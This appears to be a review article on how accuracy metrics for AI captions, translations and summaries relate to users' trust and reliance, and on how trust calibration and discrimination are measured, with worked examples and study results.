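# Fidelity and Trust in AI-Mediated Communication: Whether Accuracy Scores Predict Trust, and How Users Calibrate It

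## What fidelity, trust and calibration mean, and how each is measured

In AI-mediated communication, a computer system alters a message on its way from one person to another. Speech recognisers turn live speech into captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, translation tools carry posts and conversations into other languages, and language models condense meetings and reports or rewrite emails in a different tone. A message altered in this way is a relayed message. Its recipient often cannot check it, because she cannot hear the speech, cannot read the original language or has no time to read the full report. Engineers have many ways of scoring the accuracy of relayed messages, and psychologists have many ways of measuring trust in machines, so whether the scores predict trust depends a good deal on which measures are compared.

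In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada mourning the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's software automatically translated it into English as an announcement that Siddaramaiah himself had died. According to the BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'*, Meta apologised two days later and said it had fixed the fault. When the BBC checked again the next day, the English version said the dead actress was paying "his last respects". Siddaramaiah also complained, in The Siasat Daily's *Translation tool incorrectly declares CM Siddaramaiah dead, Meta apologises*, that users cannot turn off the translation of their posts on other people's feeds. Readers who did not know Kannada could not check the translation against the original.

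The two bad translations differ in how easily a reader could tell not to trust them. The repaired version described a dead man paying his respects, so anyone who read it could tell that something had gone wrong. The earlier one opened with a fluent English sentence, "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". The words after it became jumbled, which might have made a careful reader pause, but nothing in the English showed that someone else had died.

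Caption readers are in much the same position. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* that a caption reader has no ground truth to compare the text with and has to spot and repair errors from context. Even the ground truth is somewhat uncertain, because two hearing transcribers may write down the same audio differently.

### Fidelity and its metrics

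Fidelity is the degree to which a relayed message keeps the meaning of the original. It can fail by omission, addition or distortion. Suppose a doctor says, "So you should not take the tablets before eating." A summary of the appointment that never mentions the tablets has an omission. A summary that says "because they upset the stomach", when the doctor gave no reason, has an addition. A caption that reads "So you should take the tablets before eating" has a distortion. Although the caption drops only one word, errors are classified by meaning, and the patient receives a wrong instruction rather than an incomplete one. The translation of Siddaramaiah's post also had a distortion. The Kannada original mentioned the chief minister, the actress and the death, but the translation connected them wrongly.

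A fidelity metric is a score, from a program or from trained raters, that estimates how much meaning has survived. For captions the common one is the word error rate (WER). A program lines the caption up with a correct transcript and counts the words that the caption substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

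The doctor's sentence has nine words. The caption without "not" has one deletion, so its WER is only 1/9, or about 11%, even though the error is dangerous. A second caption, "You should not take tablets before eating", harmlessly drops "so" and "the", but its WER is twice as high, at 2/9, or about 22%.

The main weakness of WER is that it counts every word the same. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* that it also leaves out punctuation, speaker labels and background sounds. Its appeal is its low cost, since it needs only a reference transcript. Canada adopted WER as its standard for television captions, but met resistance from caption providers and found that live broadcasts could not reach the targets. In 2016 it replaced the rule with a score that weights errors by severity.

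Automated Caption Evaluation, now in its second version (ACE2), is one of two severity-weighted scores relevant here. Its designers built it for speech-recognition errors in meetings and classrooms. For each error, ACE2 estimates how important the spoken word was, using a language model to judge how predictable the word is in context, and how far the wrong word is from the right one in meaning. It combines these estimates into an impact score that starts at 0 for a perfect caption and has no upper limit. Someone still has to match the caption and transcript sentence by sentence, which is hard when a captioner has paraphrased, and ACE2, like WER, ignores punctuation and non-speech sounds. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues followed the designers' advice and scored each clip by averaging over its sentences, which can hide one very bad sentence among many good ones.

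The other score, NER, relies on trained human assessors. Its name comes from its formula:

$$\text{NER accuracy} = \frac{N - E - R}{N} \times 100$$

Here N is the number of words in the captions, E the weighted total of edition errors (bad paraphrases and cuts) and R the weighted total of recognition errors (such as "flour" for "flower"). GALMA's *Respeaking*, a guide from a media-accessibility research group at the University of Vigo, gives the weights: 0.25 for a minor error, 0.5 for a standard one and 1 for a serious one. Changes that lose no information do not lower the score. Captions need a score of at least 98% to count as fit for live broadcast. Regulators, broadcasters or subtitling companies in the UK, Spain, Australia and several other countries use the model.

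NER ranks the doctor's two captions correctly. The caption missing "not" has eight words and a serious error, so it scores 87.5%, while the one missing "so" and "the" scores 100%.

*Accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) grades errors by their effect on comprehension. Minor errors have no effect, while standard errors confuse the viewer or remove something the message needs. GALMA adds that viewers can recognise minor errors, but a serious error creates a new and false meaning and goes unrecognised because it "can appear to be correct".

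In 500 words of captions, about three minutes of ordinary speech, ten serious errors give an NER score of (500 − 10)/500, or 98%, and so do forty minor errors. The minor errors would annoy viewers, who could repair most of them, but each serious error would leave viewers with false information and no sign that it was wrong. Real captions rarely contain only one kind of error, but the same NER score is compatible with very different risks of misplaced trust. None of these caption scores accounts for delay, although captions on live American television typically run seven to twelve seconds behind the sound. Thompson and colleagues found that how closely the scores match viewers' own ratings seems to depend on whether a person or a machine made the captions.

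Translation researchers have long split quality into adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning the output carries. Fluency is how well formed and natural the output reads, regardless of the source. If a doctor advises a patient not to take tablets before eating, the translation "You should take the tablets before eating" is fluent but badly inadequate, while "Tablets before to eat not take" is adequate but not fluent. A rater needs the source, or a trusted translation of it, to judge adequacy, but raters and recipients alike can judge fluency from the output alone. Fluency matters so much for trust because it is the most available surface cue, meaning a visible feature that people can use to judge a message they cannot check. Length, polish, a citation or a label can also serve as surface cues.

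Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers now often use learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human raters' scores. One prominent metric, XCOMET, compares a translation with the source, a reference translation or both, then returns an overall score and marks the passages it classifies as errors. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) used XCOMET in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* to score English translations of French speech, with a correct English text as the reference. They also asked participants to rate adequacy from 1 to 6, and compared those ratings with converted XCOMET scores to measure how well each participant could judge a translation.

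Han and colleagues argue that a generic metric can penalise a translation for a stylistic slip or an error in grammatical case agreement, yet miss the one mistake that would mislead a particular reader. In their view, readers need a translation that is fit for their purpose. A traveller who wants the departure time can tolerate a garbled paragraph about the buffet car, but a general score doesn't reflect which passage matters to that traveller.

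Fidelity is harder to measure in summaries, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) surveys the available metrics. Older scores, such as ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. They miss synonyms, give connective words the same weight as facts, and correlate poorly with human judgements of factual correctness. Embedding scores, such as BERTScore, turn words into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compare those lists. They account for synonyms, but can rate two sentences on the same subject as similar even when they state different facts.

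Entailment checks come closer to measuring fidelity. A language model reads the source and the summary and classifies whether the summary follows from the source, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradiction indicates distortion, and "neither" indicates added content. The check misses omissions, however. If a report says that a drug worked in young patients and harmed old ones, the summary "the drug worked in young patients" still follows from the report. Checking whether the source follows from the summary does not help much, because even a good summary leaves things out.

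Question-answering checks can partly close that gap. A program writes questions, answers each one from the source and again from the summary, and reports the share of answers that agree, from 0 to 1. Questions drawn from the summary test whether the source supports its claims, while questions drawn from the source test what the summary left out, although a person or program must still decide which questions a reader would want answered. Malin and colleagues note that the score also depends on one model that writes the questions and another that answers them, so an error by either looks like infidelity in the summary. They add that the method works better for facts the text states outright than for anything that requires inference.

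Their review finds that language models acting as judges usually agree best with human judgement. Here, "human judgement" means that of people who have the source in front of them and instructions to look for errors. Agreement with them is good evidence that a metric measures fidelity, but weak evidence about recipients, who have neither the source nor the instructions.

### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and perceived quality

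In everyday speech, "trust" can mean several things that don't always occur together. Most later work starts from the account in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which reviews research on autopilots, paper mills and ship navigation. Its opening examples include the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. They treat reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about what the machine can do come before trust, and an intention comes between trust and reliance.

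The steps matter because other factors intervene at each one. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, while someone else may have little trust in a system but no alternative to it. Relying on a relayed message means acting on it, whatever one thinks of it. Deaf viewers of a live press conference, for example, often have only the captions to go on, so a researcher can infer very little about their attitude from the fact that they act on what they read.

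Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system or message that would justify a person's trust in it. For relayed messages, fidelity makes up most of it but perhaps not all, since a perfectly faithful caption that arrives ten seconds late is of little use to someone trying to join a debate. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which people infer from limited cues, often automatically. Building a reliable system therefore doesn't ensure that people will trust it.

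Perceived quality, unlike trust, is a judgment of the message as a product, such as whether it is clear, readable and well timed, and people can make it without risking anything. A viewer can rate captions poorly because they lag or cover the speaker's face and still believe every word, and a reader can admire a polished translation but be unwilling to sign a contract based on it. Many studies of captions and translations measure perceived quality and then discuss trust, but the link between the two needs its own evidence.

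Some philosophers object to the term "trust in AI". They argue that trust involves goodwill or commitment from the trusted party, which a machine lacks, so people merely rely on AI. Everett and colleagues grant that this may be right as philosophy but reply that people still treat AI as something they can trust. In one experiment they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". Researchers can measure this attitude even if the philosophical objection is correct. The objection does draw attention to the human sender of a relayed message. Trust in the sender, which may shift when the recipient learns that AI was involved in the message, is separate from trust in the tool, and researchers should specify which one they asked about.

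Researchers usually measure attitudes with rating scales. Everett and colleagues tabulate twelve, ranging from 3 items to 40. Participants rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" or "The system is reliable", usually on a numbered scale, and the researcher averages the answers. The second statement is about perceived trustworthiness rather than trust, and most of the scales mix the two. Several also mix performance with morality. The widely used trust-in-automation scale, for example, includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity", and it is not obvious how a caption reader should rate the a system's integrity. If two studies use different scales and reach different conclusions about trust, the difference in scales is the first explanation to check.

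To measure trust through behaviour, researchers can show participants a series of AI outputs, some right and some wrong, and record which ones they accept. The simplest summary is the agreement rate, the share of outputs a participant accepts, but it doesn't measure whether the participant was right to accept them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that separated over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). In 20 of them, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. This design lets researchers count how often participants switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice.

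The sequence fixes a flaw in simple counts, which is that a person who accepts correct advice may have reached the same answer by herself. But it works poorly for relayed messages, because someone who reads no Kannada has no first answer to the question of what a Kannada post says. Her reliance can only be measured with the coarser count, in which over-reliance means acting on unfaithful messages and under-reliance means rejecting faithful ones.

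Researchers also ask whether people would use a tool again. In Lee and See's scheme, this willingness is an intention, which comes between trust (an attitude) and behaviour. Convenience or price can change it without changing trust. For example, willingness to reuse a free translator that takes one second is weak evidence that people believe its output.

Incentives make the behavioural measures more precise, and the results can be more definite than those from any rating scale. Han and colleagues built a game around speech translation. Each of 45 participants saw 16 French passages with English translations, and for every sentence could either accept the machine's version or order a professional one. A question-answering program then read the resulting English passage and answered a question about it. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, with a deduction for each professional translation.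 In a four-sentence passage, ordering one reduced the reward to 9. Participants lost 6 points if they accepted the sentence that made the program fail. If a participant suspects just one sentence in a four-sentence passage and puts the chance of a critical error in it at *q*, accepting everything earns 12 − 18*q* points on average, while replacing that sentence earns a certain 9. The two are equal at *q* = 1/6, so a participant who wants points and accepts the sentence is behaving as if the chance of a critical error were below one in six.

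Economists' trust games are a less suitable measure. In these games, a player gives money to a partner, who decides how much to return, whereas a translation tool has no money to return. Some researchers have used an AI as the partner, but Everett and colleagues doubt that the result means the same thing as it does between humans, since an AI is unlikely to value money as people do.

Stated trust and observed reliance can differ in either direction. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements about as much in response to advice from either.

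### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also defined resolution and specificity, which later writers often leave out. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the machine changes trust only slightly. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A person with low specificity has the same level of trust in the whole system, regardless of mode, topic or time of day.

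Research over the past two decades has mostly added attention to individual cases. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. By that definition, a user who always follows a highly accurate system may get good results without relying on it appropriately, because she is only complying. Measurement has lagged behind the definition. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still uses a single overall rating of trust, although calibration relates trust to something else, so both need to be measured. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, typically by changing how trustworthy a tool is and recording how much people use it. Results reported under either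 name may therefore rest on the same count of how often users accepted the tool's advice.

An overall figure can leave out information. For example, two people each read 100 AI-written summaries, 80 faithful and 20 unfaithful, and decide which to accept.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries accepted, of 80 | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Unfaithful summaries accepted, of 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
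| Summaries accepted in all | 80 | 80 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 68 | 92 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0 | about 2.5 |

A and B each accept 80 of 100 summaries from a source that is right 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated when measured by the overall rate. But A's acceptances are unrelated to which summaries are faithful. A fifth of the summaries A accepts are wrong, the same proportion as in the full set, compared with one in twenty of those B accepts. A makes 68 right decisions, and would have made 80 by accepting all 100 summaries.

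B has discrimination, the ability to trust faithful messages more than unfaithful ones, case by case. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures it with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"). Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to AI advice by treating an accepted piece of correct advice as a hit and an accepted piece of incorrect advice as a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

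$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For B, 95% becomes 1.64 and 20% becomes −0.84, so d′ is about 2.5. For A, the two terms are identical, so d′ is 0.

d′ is based on a model in which each summary gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of soundness. These impressions form one bell curve for faithful summaries and another for unfaithful ones, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the impression doesn't help the reader tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. When d′ is 2.5, the curves overlap only at the edges.

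The reader also needs a cut-off for how strong her impression must be before she accepts a summary. The theory calls this the criterion and measures it separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, links the criterion to calibrated trust: over-reliance means the cut-off is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means it is too strict. This seems right but incomplete, because it does not cover user A. Suppose a warning makes A more careful, and A now accepts only half of the summaries, 40 faithful and 10 unfaithful. A fifth of the accepted summaries are still wrong, and A has rejected 40 faithful ones. Moving the cut-off changes how many summaries A accepts, but A would need better information, or more skill at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, to make better choices about which to accept.

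Measuring d′ for relayed messages can be difficult because studies often include only a few unfaithful items. A participant who rejects all of them has a false-alarm rate of 0, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count of responses and 1 to the number of items, so 0 out of 5 becomes 0.5 out of 6, or about 8%. With so few items, the estimate for one person is rough, so it makes sense to pool several tests.

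User B is unusually good at telling when the AI is right. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's first judgement disagreed with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those two rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4. This figure combines many people and tasks, and it covers only the disagreements, which may well be the hard cases. People in these studies were also deciding whether to take advice, and could examine the evidence for themselves. Recipients of a relayed message often have less evidence, so there is little reason to expect them to start near 2.5.

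When participants rate their confidence in an output instead of answering yes or no, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a person puts more confidence in a randomly chosen correct output than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports both AUC and calibration error for people judging a language model's answers. This is good practice because either measure can improve while the other does not change.

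The same distinction applies to machines that rate their own output. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) separates how well a model estimates its average error rate from how well it identifies which answers are wrong, and puts the AUC of models' confidence signals at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. A d′ of 2.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96, so a reader who relied entirely on these signals would do noticeably worse than user B, although far better than user A.

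### Between systems, between messages and over time

"Does fidelity predict trust?" can now mean three things, and a yes to one of them does not carry over to the rest.

One way to test whether fidelity predicts trust is to work out the average fidelity and average trust for each of several translation tools, and see whether the better tools get more trust. They might do so even if readers don't distinguish faithful messages from unfaithful ones. Suppose translator X is faithful in 95% of its messages and translator Y in 70%, and readers, who know the two by reputation, accept 95% of X's output and 70% of Y's without regard to which messages are faithful. Fidelity then predicts trust perfectly across the two tools, but d′ is zero within each. Averaging also cancels out the quirks of individual raters and messages, so a correlation across systems will tend to be higher than one across single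 messages. For a broadcaster choosing a captioning supplier, the comparison of systems may be all that matters.

The recipient usually has one tool and a message in front of her, so the question for her is whether that tool's faithful messages get more trust than its unfaithful ones. This is discrimination, and it is possible only if infidelity leaves a sign the reader can notice, such as garbled grammar. NER's serious errors, the ones that look correct, leave no sign in the wording, so the reader can catch them only if they conflict with something she already knows. Messages with more errors of meaning also tend to be clumsier, so people who respond only to clumsiness will appear to respond to fidelity. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the meaning and keep the prose smooth. When nearly all of a system's messages are faithful, fidelity hardly varies, and a low correlation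 with trust may reflect that rather than any failure by the readers.

A tool's fidelity can also change over the months that one person uses it, rising with an update or dropping when the conversation turns to a subject it handles badly. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for trust that keeps up with such changes. Raees and Papangelis found the development of reliance over time under-explored, with most studies scoring each interaction separately. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly once people see an algorithm fail, especially at something they consider easy. With relayed messages, failures are hard to see. The error about Siddaramaiah came to light within days because he was alive and famous, but a mistranslated message from a landlord or a cousin may never be discovered. The reader's trust can respond only to the errors she discovers, so it may hold steady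 or grow while fidelity declines, provided the faulty messages read well.

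## Correlation studies of accuracy scores and users' ratings

If recipients' trust responds to the errors they notice, messages with worse fidelity scores should usually get worse ratings. Researchers have tested this by scoring relayed messages with a fidelity metric, asking people to rate the same messages, and calculating the correlation, *r*, between scores and ratings. An *r* of 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship with the ratings, and an *r* of 1 or −1 means that a straight line through the scores predicts the ratings exactly. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance in the ratings that the scores account for, so an *r* of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter. In nearly all of these studies, people rated quality, and in very few did they rate anything close to trust.

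### Live television captions

The most complete test for captions comes from Gallaudet University, which mainly serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students. Thompson and colleagues recorded 70 clips of up to two minutes each from American television, covering news, finance, sport, talk shows and competitions. They recruited 216 regular caption users, about 13% of them hearing, and held video interviews with those who signed up online to keep out impostors. Each participant watched 16 clips, and 86 returned for a second round with different clips, for a total of 4,832 rated viewings. After each clip, participants rated the caption quality and how much of the content they had understood, both from 1 to 7.

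Every clip came in four versions. Two had the broadcaster's captions, one with the original delay and one with the timing corrected to match the sound. Humans probably produced most of these captions, but only the broadcasters know for certain. The other two versions, one in sync and one about two seconds late, had captions from a speech recogniser made by AppTek, a company that supplies American broadcasters. The researchers scored the captions with WER, ACE2 and NER, and two certified evaluators agreed on every NER score.

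For each source, they paired every clip's score with the average quality rating of its synchronised version:

| Metric | Broadcast captions: *r* | Share of variance | Speech recognition: *r* | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.687 | 47% | −0.390 | 15% |
| ACE2 | −0.631 | 40% | −0.291 | 8% |
| NER | 0.647 | 42% | 0.383 | 15% |

WER and ACE2 rise with errors and NER falls, so all six correlations have the expected sign. For broadcast captions, WER did as well as a score that takes two trained people to produce, and with only 70 clips the differences among the three metrics are too small to rank them. The difference in correlation between the two caption sources is harder to attribute to chance. The 95% intervals for WER are roughly −0.54 to −0.79 for broadcast captions and −0.17 to −0.57 for speech recognition, so they barely overlap. The same difference appears with all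 three metrics, but these results aren't independent, because they use the same clips and ratings.

Comparing the average scores of the two sources gives a different picture again:

| Average | Broadcast captions | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| WER (lower is better) | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| ACE2 (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| NER (higher is better) | 95.28 | 94.34 |
| Rated quality, in sync | 5.09 | 5.20 |
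| Rated quality, delayed | 3.66 | 4.81 |

Speech recognition was about twice as accurate as the broadcast captions, as measured by WER. Viewers who saw both in sync rated them only about a tenth of a point apart on a seven-point scale. A broadcaster who switched to speech recognition because of its WER would expect much better wording, but the audience would hardly notice an improvement. WER predicts ratings fairly well from clip to clip within the broadcast captions, but it doesn't predict how ratings differ between the two sources.

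WER is biased towards speech recognition partly because people who caption live speech cut and paraphrase, and WER counts each changed word as an error. One news clip's broadcast captions had a WER of 26.6% but an NER score of 98.85, above the threshold of 98. The speech recogniser's captions of one competition clip had a WER of only 10% but an NER score of 87.98. NER has a smaller bias in the opposite direction and put speech recognition slightly behind. The NER threshold doesn't match the ratings well either. Only 11 of the 70 broadcast transcripts and 4 of the 70 from speech recognition reached 98, yet viewers gave the synchronised captions an average of about 5 out of 7.

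Delay affected ratings far more than the choice of source. Restoring the broadcast captions' original delay, about 8.5 seconds on average, cut their rating from 5.09 to 3.66, a drop more than ten times the difference between the two sources in sync. The metrics could not register the delay because the words were the same, apart from small differences in six clips caused by a mistake with the editing software. Ratings fell further with longer delays (*r* = −0.55), and even the two-second delay lowered the rating of speech recognition by 0.39 points. Hard-of-hearing viewers, who more often listen to the sound as well, rated the broadcast captions about two points lower when they were delayed. One participant would "rather have incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words" than better ones that lag. Self-reported understanding also fell, but by less, from 5.65 to 4.74.

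### Narrow ranges of quality

A weak correlation may only mean that the scores varied little in the sample, which is known as range restriction. This is the first explanation to suspect for the speech-recognition figures, because WER varied less from clip to clip for the recogniser than for the broadcast captions (standard deviations of 12.7 and 18.0 percentage points, respectively).

There is a standard correction. If *u* is the wider standard deviation divided by the narrower one, the correlation one would expect over the wider range is

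$$r_c = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere. For WER, *u* is about 1.4, and the correlation for speech recognition rises in size from 0.39 to 0.51, still well short of the 0.69 for broadcast captions. For ACE2 it rises from 0.29 to 0.38, against 0.63 for broadcast captions. The recogniser's NER scores were more spread out than the broadcasters' (3.69 against 3.15), so the correction lowers the NER correlation from 0.38 to 0.33. A narrow range therefore explains some of the gap for WER, less for ACE2 and none for NER.

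Something else must account for the rest, and what it is matters a good deal for trust. Thompson and colleagues take viewers' experience as the standard, so they treat a weak correlation as a fault in the metric. But it could also mean that viewers missed real errors. In one clip the recogniser wrote "TICK TOCK" for TikTok, which WER counts as an error although viewers lose nothing. The correlation would be weak if most of the recogniser's errors were like that, because viewers would rightly ignore them. It would also be weak if most were fluent but wrong statements, because viewers would have no way of knowing to lower their ratings.

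NER should help to separate these possibilities, because it deducts nothing for changes that lose no information. It did no better than WER on speech recognition, which is slight evidence against the idea that harmless errors are to blame. The evidence is slight because, under the American rules that the evaluators followed, NER also deducts points for missing speaker labels and wrong punctuation, and many of the recogniser's NER errors were of this kind. Another possible explanation for why ratings followed errors more closely in broadcast captions, though only a guess, is that broadcast errors are easier to see. Broadcast captions often lost whole stretches of speech, and when captions are in sync, a viewer can see someone talking while no text appears.

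An earlier study shows how much the choice of test material can affect a correlation. In *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf*, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017) introduced ACE, the predecessor of ACE2, and tested it with 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. They took 45 sentences from staged business meetings and made two faulty transcripts of each, using real speech recogniser errors. Both transcripts in a pair had the same WER, but one had a much better ACE score. In one pair with a WER of 25%, for example, one transcript changed "lead recruiter" to "relief worker" and "teams" to "chains", while the other only dropped small words such as "on" and "of".

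Participants saw both transcripts below the correct text and rated each on a ten-level scale from "Useless" to "Useful". They preferred the transcripts with the better ACE scores, by a median of 2.5 levels. Across all the transcripts, the absolute correlation with ratings was 0.743 for ACE and 0.109 for WER, so WER seems to be a very poor predictor of users' ratings.

The design made a low correlation for WER almost inevitable. The two transcripts in each pair had the same WER, so it could not predict which one people would prefer. Across pairs, WER ranged only from 25% to 30%, compared with 0% to 72% for the broadcast captions in the Gallaudet clips. Scores within a five-point range cannot have a standard deviation above 2.5 points, so the Gallaudet spread was at least seven times as wide. With *u* = 7, the correction turns 0.109 into about 0.6, which is close to the Gallaudet result but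 may well be luck. With 90 transcripts, sampling error alone puts the original correlation anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.31, which the correction turns into a range of −0.6 to 0.9. The study therefore gives almost no information about how well WER predicts ratings in ordinary use.

The same design helped ACE, because choosing one transcript with a good ACE score and one with a bad score widens the range of ACE scores. The comparison within pairs is still good evidence that people care which words are wrong when the number of errors is equal. But these participants had the correct text in front of them, while a viewer at home would have to notice from the caption alone that "relief worker" was not what the speaker said.

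Arroyo Chavez and colleagues tested captions from real television, without showing participants the correct text. In their pilot, 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants watched clips with no sound and with the original caption delays. WER correlated only weakly with rated quality (−0.26). The correlation was weaker still (−0.15) for a version of WER that weighted errors by severity, based on a survey of caption viewers. Both figures probably understate the effect of errors, because the clips' WERs ranged only from about 12% to 43% and the delays must have affected the ratings in ways that neither metric measures.

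The main study had 54 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants and 17 hearing participants, and its clips kept the sound, with delays removed as far as possible. Across 36 clips, the correlation between WER and users' ratings was −0.36 when captions popped on in blocks and −0.44 when they scrolled up line by line. For ACE2 it was −0.63 and −0.53, so ACE2 looked like the better metric. The Gallaudet team's larger study later reproduced the ACE2 figure for broadcast captions but found WER just as good. The two results are compatible, because with only 36 clips, the true correlation behind an *r* of −0.36 could easily be anywhere from almost 0 to −0.6.

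As a check on the viewers, four of the pilot's 20 clips carried professionally made captions with an advertised accuracy of 99%. Participants rated these 5.28 on average, against 3.09 for the live captions, so they could generally tell good captions from bad ones. But for each of the four clips, some participants said they had noticed errors, and for two of the clips half did. Some of these "errors" must have been correct captions that looked odd. In the main study, relative to the professional captions, hearing participants complained more strongly than deaf and hard-of-hearing participants about too many errors in the broadcast captions. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues infer that people who can listen notice errors more easily. This fits the idea that ratings follow fidelity best when people have some access to the original.

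### Averages and individual viewers

The correlations in the Gallaudet table relate each clip's score to the average of about 17 viewers' ratings. Viewers disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points on the seven-point scale for many clips, and averaging removes much of that disagreement. WER may therefore predict a clip's average rating fairly well but any one viewer's rating poorly.

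The correlation between WER and single ratings equals its correlation with clip averages, multiplied by the standard deviation of the averages and divided by that of the single ratings. For synchronised broadcast captions, single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.50. If the clip averages had a standard deviation of 0.75, the correlation of −0.687 would fall to about −0.34, and WER would account for 12% of the variance in single ratings, compared with 47% of the variance in clip averages. The 0.75 is an assumption, but the researchers have published the ratings, so anyone can calculate the real figure.

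A regulator who wants to know which programmes have captions that viewers tend to dislike can use the averages. The individual figure is the relevant one for predicting whether a particular deaf viewer will give less credit to a bad caption than to a good one, because the averages would overstate the link.

Some researchers discard disagreement between raters. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) showed 119 people a correct transcript of audiobook speech with two machine transcripts, and asked them to choose the better one. People chose the transcript with the lower WER in 75% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Character error rate, which applies the same calculation to letters instead of words, matched their choices in 86% of cases. The best of the metrics based on meaning, which take more computation, was not significantly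 better than character error rate.

These percentages cover only the 48% of the 1,000 comparisons on which the annotators were unanimous. Unanimity by pure chance would be 25%, which implies three annotators per comparison, so on the other 52% two annotators disagreed with the third. A metric that always picked the majority's choice would match a given annotator two times in three on those split comparisons and about 83% of the time over the whole set, and no metric could do better. The annotators disagreed this much even with the correct transcript in view, so some disagreement among ordinary viewers must come from taste and not from missed errors.

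Kim, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric*, used two sets of user ratings, one of 71,000 and one of 36,000, and found that a metric of how far a transcript's meaning is from that of the correct text tracked perceived quality better than word error rate (WER) did. So many ratings make the correlation precise, but they don't show whether an individual reader can tell which transcripts are wrong.

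### Translations that readers believe

Translation metrics have been tested less in this way with ordinary users. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) argues that standard metrics serve to rank models, and that people merely assume the scores also reflect how useful a translation is to a lay user. The study closest to a test of trust used human fidelity scores instead of an automatic metric.

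Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, measured believability, which is how likely a reader thinks it is that a translation has the same meaning as an original she has not seen. Believability is much closer to trust than rated quality is, because it is a belief about fidelity. The researchers machine-translated 1,976 passages from TED talks in Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. Sixty-three professional translators scored the English passages for fluency and believability, then saw the source and scored adequacy.

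Across the three languages, believability had a correlation of 0.94 with fluency and 0.73 with adequacy. Fluency and adequacy had a correlation of 0.69 with each other, meaning that systems that wrote bad English also tended to get the meaning wrong. Most of the correlation between believability and adequacy could therefore have come from readers judging the English alone. Partial correlations remove the part that a third measure can explain. With fluency held constant, the correlation between believability and adequacy falls to about 0.33, while the correlation between believability and fluency is still about 0.88 with adequacy held constant.

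Common sense may account for some of what fluency leaves unexplained. The translators found "we need a human body. we should eat it." fluent but not believable, and it was in fact a bad translation. They believed "there was a fire on 9 days ago" despite its grammar, and its meaning was adequate. Context and general knowledge let readers catch some errors that grammar doesn't reveal, but only when the errors produce something strange.

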